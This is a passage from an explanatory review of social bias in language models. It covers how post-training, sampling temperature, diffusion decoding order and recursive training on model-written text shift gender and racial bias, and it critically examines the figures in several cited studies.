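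Post-training also increased the variety of stories about men more than that of stories about women. Gadhia and colleagues measured variety by how much the stories written for one prompt differed in content. When the prompt specified a man, variety rose by 0.99 standard deviations after supervised fine-tuning, and was 0.69 and 0.84 above the base model after the two later stages. When the prompt specified a woman, variety rose by 0.27 after fine-tuning, but the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero after the later stages. In the base model, stories about women were more varied than stories about men by 0.23 standard deviations. After post-training, the model's stories included more women, but its stories about women were less varied than those about men by about half a standard deviation.

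This gap mostly disappeared when the model chose the gender itself. Post-training also made the stories less positive for both genders, but the drop was smaller for women when the prompt stated the gender.

### OLMo 7B and overcorrection

The outputs of the earlier OLMo 7B also shifted towards women, and its data make the likely cause easier to see. Thaler and colleagues compared the base model with a fine-tuned version and one that had also received preference training. The table gives each version's stereotype score, which ranges from 0 (an equal gender split) to 0.5 (only one gender).

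| Sector | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Business and finance | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Healthcare support | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Transportation | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Protective service | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Average of all occupations | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The final model over-represented women in most occupations, so the rise from 0.21 to 0.25 was not a partial return to the base model's bias. The scores show the size of a bias but not its direction. A general shift towards women would produce the pattern in the table. Engineering and protective service started from the same score, but engineering reached an equal split after fine-tuning and then seems to have gone past it, while protective service moved more slowly and only reached balance at the end. Healthcare support was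 balanced at the start, so the same shift unbalanced it.

Post-training overcorrects when it moves a bias past the chosen reference, leaving the model biased in the opposite direction. A model that portrays half of all engineers as women has overcorrected relative to the workforce, where fewer than half of engineers are women, but not relative to an equal split.

The tuning data for OLMo 7B leaned towards men. In the fine-tuning set, 61% of the gendered associations with occupations were male and 39% female, which is more balanced than the pretraining corpus. In the preference data, the average imbalance towards men was 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers pushed the model away from stereotypes.

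This is plausible because in preference training the model learns from the contrast between two answers. Accepted answers that lean towards men can still push a model towards women if the rejected answers lean towards men even more. The method also has no built-in target, such as an equal split or the share of women in the workforce. The model stops shifting when the penalty for moving away from its starting point balances the reward, which can happen well past either of those levels. Similar effects might explain why most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black names in hiring, though their experiment did not examine the training.

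### Rejecting a stereotype and still using it

Post-training reduces some open expressions of prejudice. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models praised the speaker's group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

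Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people express when asked for their views, from implicit bias, which shows up in indirect tests of what they associate with a group. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed a similar split in language models in their work on dialect prejudice. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, turned the indirect test into a prompt that works on any chatbot.

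The prompt lists words and asks the model to write one of two group labels after each. For example, it might list seven words about home and seven about office work, to go with the names Julia and Ben. The score is

(share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about the office) − 1

The word test has a model assign words to names or groups, and scores how closely its choices follow a stereotype. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the model followed the stereotype for every word. If Julia gets five home words and two office words, and Ben gets two home words and five office words, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. GPT-4 answered "unknown" to 98% of the ambiguous BBQ questions, but in one example from the word test, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". Across eight models, Bai and colleagues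 found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

In another test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black candidate and a White candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive post. The bias was weaker when the researchers asked about one person at a time, so a test that never compares two people can miss it.

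A model can reject openly biased requests and still show bias when sorting words because its probabilities depend on the prompt. Post-training includes many examples that openly ask for a judgement about a group, and the model learns to decline or disagree. A request to sort words looks harmless, so the associations from pretraining still guide the answer. The refusals fit this explanation, because the models refused about 20% of the decision tests but none of the word tests.

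With each additional point on the word association test, GPT-4's odds of making a discriminatory choice rose by a factor of about 2.7. But GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same prompt, so its word pairs may have influenced the decision that followed. The decision tasks also closely resembled the word tests, and the associations may be less predictive of real decisions.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao et al., 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, using two kinds of matched prompts. One kind stated a racial stereotype and asked for agreement, and the other asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with other words. Agreement with the stereotypes fell from 49.6% to 8.13% after post-training, but the share of word pairings that linked "black" with negative traits, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would give 50%.

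The researchers looked for the reason in a smaller Llama 3 model. They copied the model's internal representation of "black" or "white" from a word-pairing prompt into a question about whether a word meant a race or a colour. This pushed the post-trained model's answer towards colour, while the base model gave the two meanings similar weight. The researchers therefore think that post-training suppresses bias only when the model represents a word as racial. When they replaced the representation in the word-pairing prompts with one from a phrase that was clearly about race, biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

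However, if the model reads "black" as a colour, some of the 91.4% may reflect colour symbolism, such as black for gloom, rather than how it treats Black people. When the prompt explicitly described the words as colours, the figure was similar, at 93.6%. With names that signal race, it fell to 38.5%, below the level of random pairing. These results show that the model's protection depends on how clearly the prompt signals race, but they are not enough to conclude that post-training made it more prejudiced against Black people. But names did not remove bias in Bai and colleagues' hiring test, where GPT-4 steered applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names towards lower-status jobs.

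### What newer tests find

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes with and without this step. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181 when it reasoned first. For OpenAI, they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning (0.413) and o3 with it (0.130), so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 barely changed and stayed close to 0.5.

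Reasoning reduced measured bias most for the stereotype linking Black people with guilt and hardly at all for skin tone, where words such as "dark" and "light" have many non-social uses. It did not weaken associations between words unrelated to social groups. This fits the idea that a model applies what it learned about prejudice once its written reasoning has made clear that the task involves a stereotype. A developer can therefore change a model's measured bias by changing its reasoning setting, without retraining it.

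The same model can also favour a group in one task and disfavour it in another. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave four models tasks that mentioned a person's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. When they told the models to answer exam questions as such a person, only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference, fewer than chance would usually produce. When a user asked whether an answer was correct, every significant difference between the sexes favoured women, including for wrong answers. But when users asked what salary to request, the models often gave women lower figures. Across all groups, 111 of 400 salary comparisons differed significantly, compared with about 20 expected by chance at the usual threshold. The researchers tested only finished models, so they cannot say which training stage produced either tendency.

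### Why preference training narrows the answers

Preference training can also make a model's answers more alike, partly because people tend to prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that raters favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias. A reward that matches the raters' choices perfectly will also favour these answers.

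The effect follows from the formula for preference training. Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality s(y) plus a bonus for familiarity, a · log P_old(y). Then

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y)^(1 + a/β) · exp(s(y) / β)

If a equals β and all the answers are equally good, training squares the old probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. For example, two kinds of story with probabilities of 70% and 30% end up at about 84% and 16%. This effect makes common answers more common, so it can strengthen a stereotype even while other preferences shift the model's stories towards women.

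Sharpening the distribution in post-training also makes rare answers much harder to find by sampling. If one kind of story has a probability of 10% and the only alternative has 90%, the rarer kind has an 81% chance of appearing at least once in sixteen draws. Squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 100% reduces the 10% to 1.2%, and the chance of seeing that kind in sixteen draws falls to 18%. More draws will eventually turn it up, but its average share stays at 1.2% instead of returning to 10%.

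Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers per prompt from different versions of OLMo 3 on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, to see where models lose variety. The table shows each change as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version of OLMo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
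| Think (reasons first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed more variety from both the Instruct and Think versions than preference training did, though preference training also removed a good deal from the Instruct version. The Think version learned from the answers of only two teacher models and had little variety left by the time its preference training began. Other studies reached different conclusions. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it, while *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning can either increase or reduce variety. The effect evidently depends on the model and the training data as well as the method.

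Some of the loss of variety comes from models making fewer mistakes, but 57% to 64% of the loss on maths problems remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers. On stories, which have no correct answer, the two finished models lost about 63% of the base model's variety, although a language model judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. The Think version's vocabulary became more varied as its plots became more alike, so a reader who looks only at the wording could easily miss the loss. On questions about contested values, the Think version's variety fell by 78%, but the measure does not show whose views disappeared.

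These results seem to contradict Gadhia and colleagues, who found that post-training made stories by the same family of models more varied. Both teams measured variety by the average distance between texts, so the difference probably comes from the prompts. Gadhia and colleagues asked for a worker's background, aspirations and daily life, and gave the base model the first words of the story, which may have kept its stories similar. Karouzos and colleagues used much more open prompts, which a base model can answer in many different ways. Post-training may therefore reduce variety in open-ended writing but increase it in tightly specified stories.

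The loss of variety reduces what a user gains from asking again. On primary-school maths problems, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24% but the Think model's by only 0.4%. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve. Two versions that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems give a fairer comparison. The one whose correct answers were twice as varied gained 15% from taking the most common answer, and the other gained 7%.

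## How temperature and other sampling settings change bias in the output

Once training ends, a model always gives the same probabilities for the same text, but the software that runs it can use settings such as temperature to reshape those probabilities before drawing a token. Changing these settings takes no retraining, so it looks like an easy way to reduce bias. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) notes that many deployed systems do not reveal their settings, and presents methods for inferring some of them from the output.

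### What the settings do

Temperature, written τ, divides every token's score before the software turns the scores into probabilities. If P_1 is a token's probability at temperature 1, the odds between two tokens A and B at temperature τ are

P_τ(A) / P_τ(B) = (P_1(A) / P_1(B))^(1/τ)

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds are squared to 2.25 to 1, and the split is about 69 to 31. At temperature 2 the odds fall to their square root, about 1.22 to 1, and the split is about 55 to 45. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, is the limit as temperature approaches zero and gives a split of 100 to 0. In a single choice between two options, temperature can widen or narrow the gap between their probabilities, but it can't make the less likely option the more likely one.

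Two other common settings delete unlikely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If one option has 92% and the other 8%, the first reaches a top-p limit of 0.9 by itself, so the second is deleted and the split becomes 100 to 0. A split of 88 to 12 would not change. Lowering the temperature first can cause top-p to delete an option it would otherwise keep. At temperature 0.5, a split of 80 to 20 becomes 94 to 6, and applying top-p at 0.9 then deletes the less likely option.

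One early name or pronoun can settle a character's gender for the rest of a story. If a lower temperature raises the probability of "he" at that point from 60% to 69%, about 69% of the finished stories will be about men, however long they are. A higher temperature can make the rest of the wording much more varied without making the characters' genders much more balanced.

### When temperature can reverse a preference

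The two-option rule applies to tokens, but a social group usually corresponds to many tokens. Suppose a model opens a story with one of four names. "Elias" has a probability of 40%, and three women's names have 20% each. At temperature 1, 60% of the stories are about women. At temperature 0.5, 43% are, and with greedy decoding every story is about Elias. Lowering the temperature didn't change the order of the four names, but it reversed the preference between the groups because the women's share was split among several less likely names. The same reversal can happen over several steps if the most common opening leads to a man and many rarer openings lead to women.

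Averages across occupations can hide the effect of temperature, just as they can hide bias amplification. If a model writes 80% of nurses and 20% of carpenters as women, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes these figures to 94% and 6%, but the average stays at 50%. In *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, wrote stories about 60 occupations. Switching from temperature 1 to greedy decoding raised the overall share of women only from 78.6% to 81.7%, but the share in individual occupations may have changed more.

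### Tone in early models

Researchers first studied these settings on GPT-2 and similar models, mostly by scoring the tone of short completions. Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, generated 100 completions per setting for prompts such as "The man worked as". As they raised the temperature, the share of GPT-2's completions that portrayed the person negatively rose from 26.6% to 32.9% for men and from 15.6% to 28.1% for women. The gap shrank from 11 points to about 5, but only because negative portrayals of women increased faster.

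Sampling settings could also change which group the output favoured. In GPT-2's text about Christians and Muslims, the group described in a more favourable tone changed when top-p passed about 0.65. Akyürek and colleagues found a similar reversal in ten-token completions, which were more toxic for men at temperature 0.6 and for women at 1.0. Such reversals are compatible with the two-option rule because tone depends on many words. Dhamala and colleagues found more negative words at higher top-p, and the size of that increase could differ between groups.

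On other measures, however, less random methods produced less biased text. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) reports tests in which beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and outputs the most probable, scored lowest on three measures of bias. Greedy decoding scored slightly higher, and top-k and top-p sampling scored higher still. The less random methods also produced much more repetitive text. GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, used 440 different words with greedy decoding and 2,074 with top-p sampling, so the greedy texts could differ less between groups.

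### Gender shares and ratings

Thaler and colleagues tested OLMo 7B with four sampling settings: unmodified sampling, top-k at 40, top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7. They ran a regression for each version of the model and found that sampling setting and prompt type had statistically significant effects on women's share of the texts, but explained less than 3% of its variation. They conclude that the practical effect was minimal.

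However, a figure below 3% is compatible with a noticeable effect. The base model's typical split was 85 to 15, and for a single choice a temperature of 0.7 would sharpen this to 92 to 8. Suppose one of the four settings lowered women's share by seven points in every occupation, and the share otherwise varied with a standard deviation of 20 points. The setting would explain only about 2% of the variation, because occupations differ by so much more. A regression on women's share can also miss a setting that raises it in some jobs and lowers it in others, as with the nurses and carpenters. The result shows that changing the setting leaves most of the difference between occupations in place.

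A study of job applicant ratings had a similar result. For *Computer says 'no'*, Lippens (2024) asked ChatGPT in June 2023 to rate fictitious applicants for 1,920 vacancies in Belgium, changing only the name between applicants for the same job. On a scale of 1 to 100, applicants with Dutch names scored on average between 0.96 and 2.42 points higher than those in the eight other ethnic groups. Temperatures from 0 to 1.5 had no significant effect on these gaps. But about 60% of the 34,560 ratings used temperature 0, so each of the six other temperatures had an average of only about 250 ratings per ethnic group. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the gap between two groups at any one of those temperatures has a standard error of more than one point, and the experiment could easily have missed a change of half the original gap.

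More recent tests also found small effects. *FAIRGAMER* (2025), a benchmark of decisions by characters in video games, reports that raising DeepSeek-V3.2's temperature from 0 to 1 improved its fairness score by about 5% at most. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that Phi-3, a small model told to answer survey questions as a member of a given group, gave less varied answers than people did, even at high temperatures, which are supposed to increase variety. Very high temperatures also produce more unusable answers, which limits how far a user can reduce a strong preference this way.

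### Agreement with stereotypes

Higher temperature can also appear to increase bias. Pandey and Chhetri (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, on stereotypes from Nepal, such as the claim that men of the Tharu people are naturally good at farming and not at studying. The models rated their agreement with each stereotype and with an opposing statement from 0 to 100. They rated the stereotype higher in 36% of pairs at temperature 0 and in 43% at temperature 1. Raising top-p from 0.3 to 1 increased this share from 36.4% to 41.4%. Pandey and Chhetri conclude that more randomness amplifies this kind of bias.

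Random variation in the ratings could produce the same rise even if the model's average ratings stayed the same. If a model rated both statements at random, the stereotype would be rated higher about half the time, so adding noise to ratings that favour the stereotype in 36% of pairs tends to move that figure towards 50%. Noise also breaks ties, which the researchers counted as unbiased. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by averaging many ratings of each statement at each temperature and checking whether the averages changed.

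In the other half of the study, the models continued the first six words of a stereotyped sentence, and software checked whether the result was closer to the stereotype or its opposite. At every temperature, between 74.0% and 75.5% of continuations counted as stereotyped. This figure is hard to interpret because the prompt came from the stereotyped sentence. The stated rule also required a similarity above 0.7, but the average similarity was about 0.22, too low for three quarters of the texts to have passed. The lack of change across temperatures may still be real, but the percentage of stereotyped continuations is unreliable.

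### Biased rules in computer code

Models can also write social bias into programs, for example by adding a point to an applicant's score for being male. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete functions that score job applicants, college applicants and patients. They counted a program as biased if it gave different scores to different groups. As they raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the share of biased programs from Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 51% to 43%. The quality of its code, which an automated checker scored from 0 to 1, also fell, from 0.71 to 0.65. For Qwen3-8B, the only model in this comparison with built-in reasoning, the share of biased programs stayed between 62% and 64%, and code quality changed little.

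Llama's improvement may partly reflect worse code, since a program that omits or garbles its scoring rules has fewer biased rules to detect. In the same study, prompting CodeLlama-7B to reason step by step cut its share of biased programs from 78% to 21%, but its quality score also fell from 0.47 to 0.14.

In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested generated programs for bias by running them. They gave four older models 343 tasks, such as selecting people suited to journalism, and collected five programs per task at each temperature. A program counted as biased if it treated two people differently when they differed only in a trait such as gender, age or employment status. More than 95% of the programs ran at every setting, so broken code cannot explain much of the result. The table shows the percentage of biased programs.

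| Model | Temperature 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.6 | 60.3 | 64.4 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| CodeLlama-70b | 28.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 65.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.7 | 44.4 | 42.7 | 41.2 | 38.6 |
| codechat-bison | 40.1 | 35.5 | 28.1 | 21.8 | 19.4 |

Lowering the temperature more than doubled the share of biased programs from CodeLlama and halved the share from codechat-bison, a Google model. For GPT-3.5, the overall share rose, and the share of programs with a bias by employment status rose from 33.2% to 40.1%, but the share with a gender bias fell from 20.9% to 15.2%. Small differences in these data may be unreliable, because in two places the score for a single trait is higher than the overall score, which should be impossible if both describe the same programs. The changes for CodeLlama and codechat-bison are too large and regular for this inconsistency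 to matter much.

Lowering the temperature makes the features shared by a model's most probable programs more common in the output. If those programs include a rule about age, the rule spreads to more of the output, and if they don't, it is removed. The number of alternatives also matters. If every task involved only one choice, between a biased and an unbiased program, going from temperature 1 to 0.2 could raise CodeLlama's average from 28.5% to about 42% at most. The average actually rose to 65%, which is possible if the unbiased programs come in many versions, each with a low probability, like the three women's names in the earlier example. The effect of temperature therefore depends on the model, the task and the trait, and a user can't predict it from the amount of bias at the default setting.

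### The order of writing in diffusion language models

Ordinary language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. It can fill several blanks at once, which makes it faster. Its software selects which blanks to fill first as well as which words to put there, and Che and colleagues showed that the choice of order can add a bias of its own.

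They tested two openly available models of this type, LLaDA and Dream. At each step, LLaDA's default software draws a word for every blank and keeps the words with the highest probabilities. Suppose that at one blank "he" has 60% and "she" 40%. If the software draws "he", the word has a good chance of being among those it keeps. If it draws "she", the lower probability makes it more likely that the software will discard the word and draw again at the next step, when "he" gets another chance. The final odds are

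odds in the output = odds in the model × Γ

where Γ is how much more readily the software keeps the likelier word. Che and colleagues estimated Γ at about 2.3 for LLaDA. This turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into 3.45 to 1, so the 40% option appears only about 22% of the time.

To estimate what the model would write without the software's influence, the researchers read the probabilities of female and male pronouns while all the blanks were still empty. They confirmed that these probabilities closely matched the results of slow, unmodified sampling. In a story about a manager, LLaDA gave a 66% probability that the manager was a woman, but only 21% of the managers were women when the default software was used. Favouring the likelier word cannot explain this drop, because it should have raised the share of women above 66%.

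The order of writing seems to explain this. The software first fills the blanks where the model is most confident, and those words make a male character more probable before any pronoun appears. In one experiment, the researchers began some stories in this order and others in random order, then finished all of them in random order. They used only prompts for which the model had no strong gender preference. The characters were men in 69% of the stories begun in order of confidence and 49% of those begun in random order. Filling in four words per step instead of one raised the share of men on such prompts from 55% to 80%, so a developer who speeds up the model may also make more of its characters men. Dream shifted towards men in every order tested, including random order, so the cause may not be the same in every model.

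Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 did not stop LLaDA's default software from exaggerating the model's preferences, because the software kept discarding the less likely words that a higher temperature produced. A version that chose which blanks to fill before drawing the words could match the model's own probabilities, but only at temperatures where the writing became incoherent. At temperature 1, 87% of the texts it was meant to write in English contained Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

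Che and colleagues instead had the software choose the character's gender before writing the story. It puts "she", "he" or "they" in a suitable blank, and the model writes the rest of the story around it. When the target was an equal split between women and men, the results came within 1.4 percentage points of it, and at least 98% of the stories kept the chosen gender. The stories were also more fluent than those from the default software. Stating the gender in the prompt achieved the same balance, but about 3% of those stories remarked on the character's gender as unusual, compared with under 0.5% by default. The method works when a single pronoun identifies the group, but it does not yet handle cases where a name of several tokens does so, and someone still has to choose the target.

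Bias scores on multiple-choice tests also depend on these settings. Saito, Oba and colleagues (*Beyond Model Weights*, 2026) tested three models, LLaDA, a later version of LLaDA, and Dream, on questions adapted from BBQ, using 24 combinations of settings for each. On ambiguous questions, each model's bias score varied by more than 40% between combinations, and the ranking of the models often changed. Some of the variation may come from unreadable answers, which the researchers left out of the scores. Such answers became much more common when the models filled many blanks at once, especially for Dream.

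At LLaDA's default setting, the bias score was 0.465 for age but only 0.039 for gender, on a scale where 1 means every answer follows the stereotype. The gender score does not predict what Che and colleagues found in the same model's stories. Fine-tuning the models on similar questions lowered their bias scores on average, but the scores still depended on the settings. After one common form of fine-tuning, LLaDA could rank anywhere from least to most biased of the three models, depending on how the software filled in the blanks.

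## What happens when models are trained on model-written text

Text that a model writes with these settings can become training data, because people publish it and developers later collect it from the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates, from more than five million pages, that the share of webpages containing AI-generated text rose from almost nothing before 2022 to nearly 25% by August 2026. The share was lower on .gov and .edu sites, and lowest on the pages most central to the web's network of links, so a corpus of well-known sites would contain less AI-generated text. Some developers also use model-written text on purpose, as the Allen Institute did when it trained OLMo 3 on answers from GPT-4 and other models.

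### How rare cases disappear

A model learns the proportions in its corpus and writes new text, some of which enters the corpus of a later model. Even if every model learns perfectly and samples at temperature 1, rare cases can disappear by chance. Suppose 1% of the surgeon biographies in a corpus describe a woman who trained abroad. If a model writes 100 new surgeon biographies, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none of them describes such a woman. A model that learns about surgeons only from those 100 biographies would then have no example to copy, and neither would later models that learn about surgeons only from its output.

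Chance can raise a group's share as well as lower it, but a sampling temperature below 1 always pushes towards the more common option. If each model trains only on the previous model's text, and a single choice decides the group, then

odds after t rounds = (original odds)^(1/τ^t)

At a temperature of 0.9, one round of training changes a 70/30 split only to 72/28, but five rounds change it to 81/19. At 0.7, five rounds change it to 99/1.

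Models get worse as they train on more and more text from earlier models, which researchers call model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2023, distinguished an early stage, when a model loses information about rare cases, from a late one, when its output barely resembles the original data. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of the term across 28 papers. They consider the most catastrophic of the predicted outcomes avoidable, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously and warn that it can harm marginalised groups most.

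Average quality measures can miss this effect. If 3% of a test text concerns a small group and the model's loss on that part rises by 20%, the average loss rises by only about 0.6%. A 1% drop in loss on the rest of the text would more than offset that increase.

### The fairness collapse experiment

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether gender bias grows before a decline in quality becomes visible. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a base model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions, then ran five rounds of training on model-written ones. In the seeded version, the model received the first 30 tokens of a human biography and wrote the rest at a temperature of 0.9, so it wrote about 52% of the average text. In the few-shot version, it received three human biographies as examples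 and wrote a complete new one.

After each round, the latest model wrote the biographies for the next round. The researchers compared two ways of training on them. One restarted from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) every round, so only the text carried anything over from earlier rounds. The other continued training the latest model, so the changes to its parameters accumulated too.

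To measure bias, they had the model read human-written biographies it had not trained on and choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician. The score combines the differences between men and women in each profession p:

gap = √( Σ_p (% of men correct − % of women correct)² / 28 )

A gap of zero means the model recognises men and women equally well in every profession. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

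| Round | Seeded, continuing | Seeded, restarting | Few-shot, continuing | Few-shot, restarting | Human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 17.51 | 16.36 | 16.39 | 12.57 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 17.40 | 18.82 | 16.44 | 11.31 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 14.15 | 15.64 | 18.15 | 12.44 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 18.34 | 13.93 | 19.66 | 12.57 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 17.92 | 13.45 | 18.90 | – |

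With continued training on seeded text, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38. SoFA, a second score that measures how much the probability of a stereotyped statement depends on the gender it mentions, rose from 0.509 to 1.020. Meanwhile, perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow while ordinary measures still look good, which they call fairness collapse.

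Repeated training on human biographies did not widen the gap (see the human-text column), which is good evidence that the model-written text caused the rise. The largest changes followed stereotypes. By the fifth round of continued seeded training, the model recognised male attorneys (with paralegal as the alternative) 49 points more often than female ones, up from 21. It recognised female nurses (with physician as the alternative) 43 points more often than male ones, up from 9. The gap is calculated from squared differences, so large differences add a lot to it. If these two professions had stayed at their starting values, the gap would have ended at 15.6 instead of 19.38.

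### Did bias grow before quality fell?

The evidence on timing is weaker. The researchers calculated perplexity on each round's own training text, and model-written biographies are usually more predictable than those written by people. The improvement may therefore mean only that the text became more uniform.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the model's score fell from 42.14% to 32.08% over the same five rounds. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model lost almost 60% of its lead over guessing. The largest rise in the gap came in round four, after the MMLU score had already dropped to 35.54%. But MMLU is a poor sign of model collapse here, because the score was also low after four extra rounds on human text (34.57%) and after four rounds on seeded text (33.82%). Most of the decline probably came from training a small model only on biographies.

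The restarted models support the researchers' reading better. After one round on seeded text, the gap was already 17.51 while MMLU was practically unchanged at 42.16%, so bias did increase first. However, the gap was only 17.92 four rounds later, which looks more like a single increase than a loop that strengthens bias every round.

Results on another test, CrowS-Pairs, show no steady trend. The test measures how often a model gives a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two nearly identical sentences. With continued seeded training, that share rose from 57.81% to 61.25% after one round but ended at 55.63%.

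In the few-shot version with continued training, the gap peaked at 18.82 and then returned almost to its starting value. By then the model was no better than guessing on MMLU (24.63%), and its accuracy on professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. A failing model can look fairer because it makes more mistakes about everyone. The recovery was also uneven, as the difference disappeared for attorneys but grew from 9 points to 29 for nurses and from 5 to 32 for personal trainers.

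Proskurina and colleagues describe continued training as worse than restarting, but for few-shot text the final gap was larger after restarting. Even for seeded text, the final gaps differ by only 1.5 points. The study gives no error ranges, and results for single professions vary widely between rounds. The difference for physicians went from 5 points to 44 and then to 12 in the last three rounds of continued seeded training. The SoFA scores differ more clearly between the two methods, at 1.020 for continuing and 0.656 for restarting.

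### What human text can prevent

Many experiments on model collapse throw away the old corpus after every round, whereas real developers can keep it. Suppose each round produces a batch of text of the same size. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of random variance to a group's share, and in this simple model 100 batches give 100 times the variance of one. If the batches accumulate, batch number t is only 1/t of the corpus, and the variance becomes

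1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...

times that of a single batch. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) describes how keeping the original data together with all later model output avoids collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise concludes that accumulating data makes the error level off, rather than merely delaying collapse.

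Accumulation is less effective against a bias that every model adds in the same direction. Suppose each model raises women's share of nurses by two percentage points above their share in its corpus. Five rounds of replacement add ten points. If the text accumulates, the same five rounds add 2 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6), or 2.9 points, and the bias keeps growing more and more slowly. This fits an experiment on US political news in Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, in which GPT-2 became more politically skewed with each training cycle, mostly to the right, and accumulating text did not stop this even when collapse was under control.

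A steady supply of new human text can limit the bias. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved that if each model exaggerates the bias of its corpus by at most δ, and a share h of the new text in every round comes from people, the total exaggeration never exceeds δ/h. If c is the extra bias in the corpus once it has stopped changing, the new text must contain the same extra bias on average, so c = (1 − h)(c + δ). The model's total exaggeration, c + δ, is therefore δ/h. If δ is two points, the limit is four points when half the new text is human and ten points when a fifth of it is.

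The size of δ depends partly on how the model produces its output, because always picking the most likely answer exaggerates a majority and unmodified sampling does not. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiment with an image-labelling system, women made up 70% of the people in a set of activities associated with women. The first model labelled 90% of the people in those activities as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95% when half the new labels came from models and 97% when 80% did. By contrast, the share of toxic text from GPT-2 stayed at 14.5% through 13 rounds of top-p sampling, even though models wrote 80% of the new continuations.

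Researchers still disagree about how much human text is enough. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, trained chains of 20 models on Twitter posts and found almost no loss of quality or variety when models wrote a sixteenth of the new text. The losses grew with that share and levelled off at about a half. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows mathematically that some damage generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. These findings are compatible, because an error can stop growing and still be higher than it would have been with human text alone. Proskurina and colleagues did not test whether adding complete human biographies to each round would have kept the gap down.

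### Which way the bias moves

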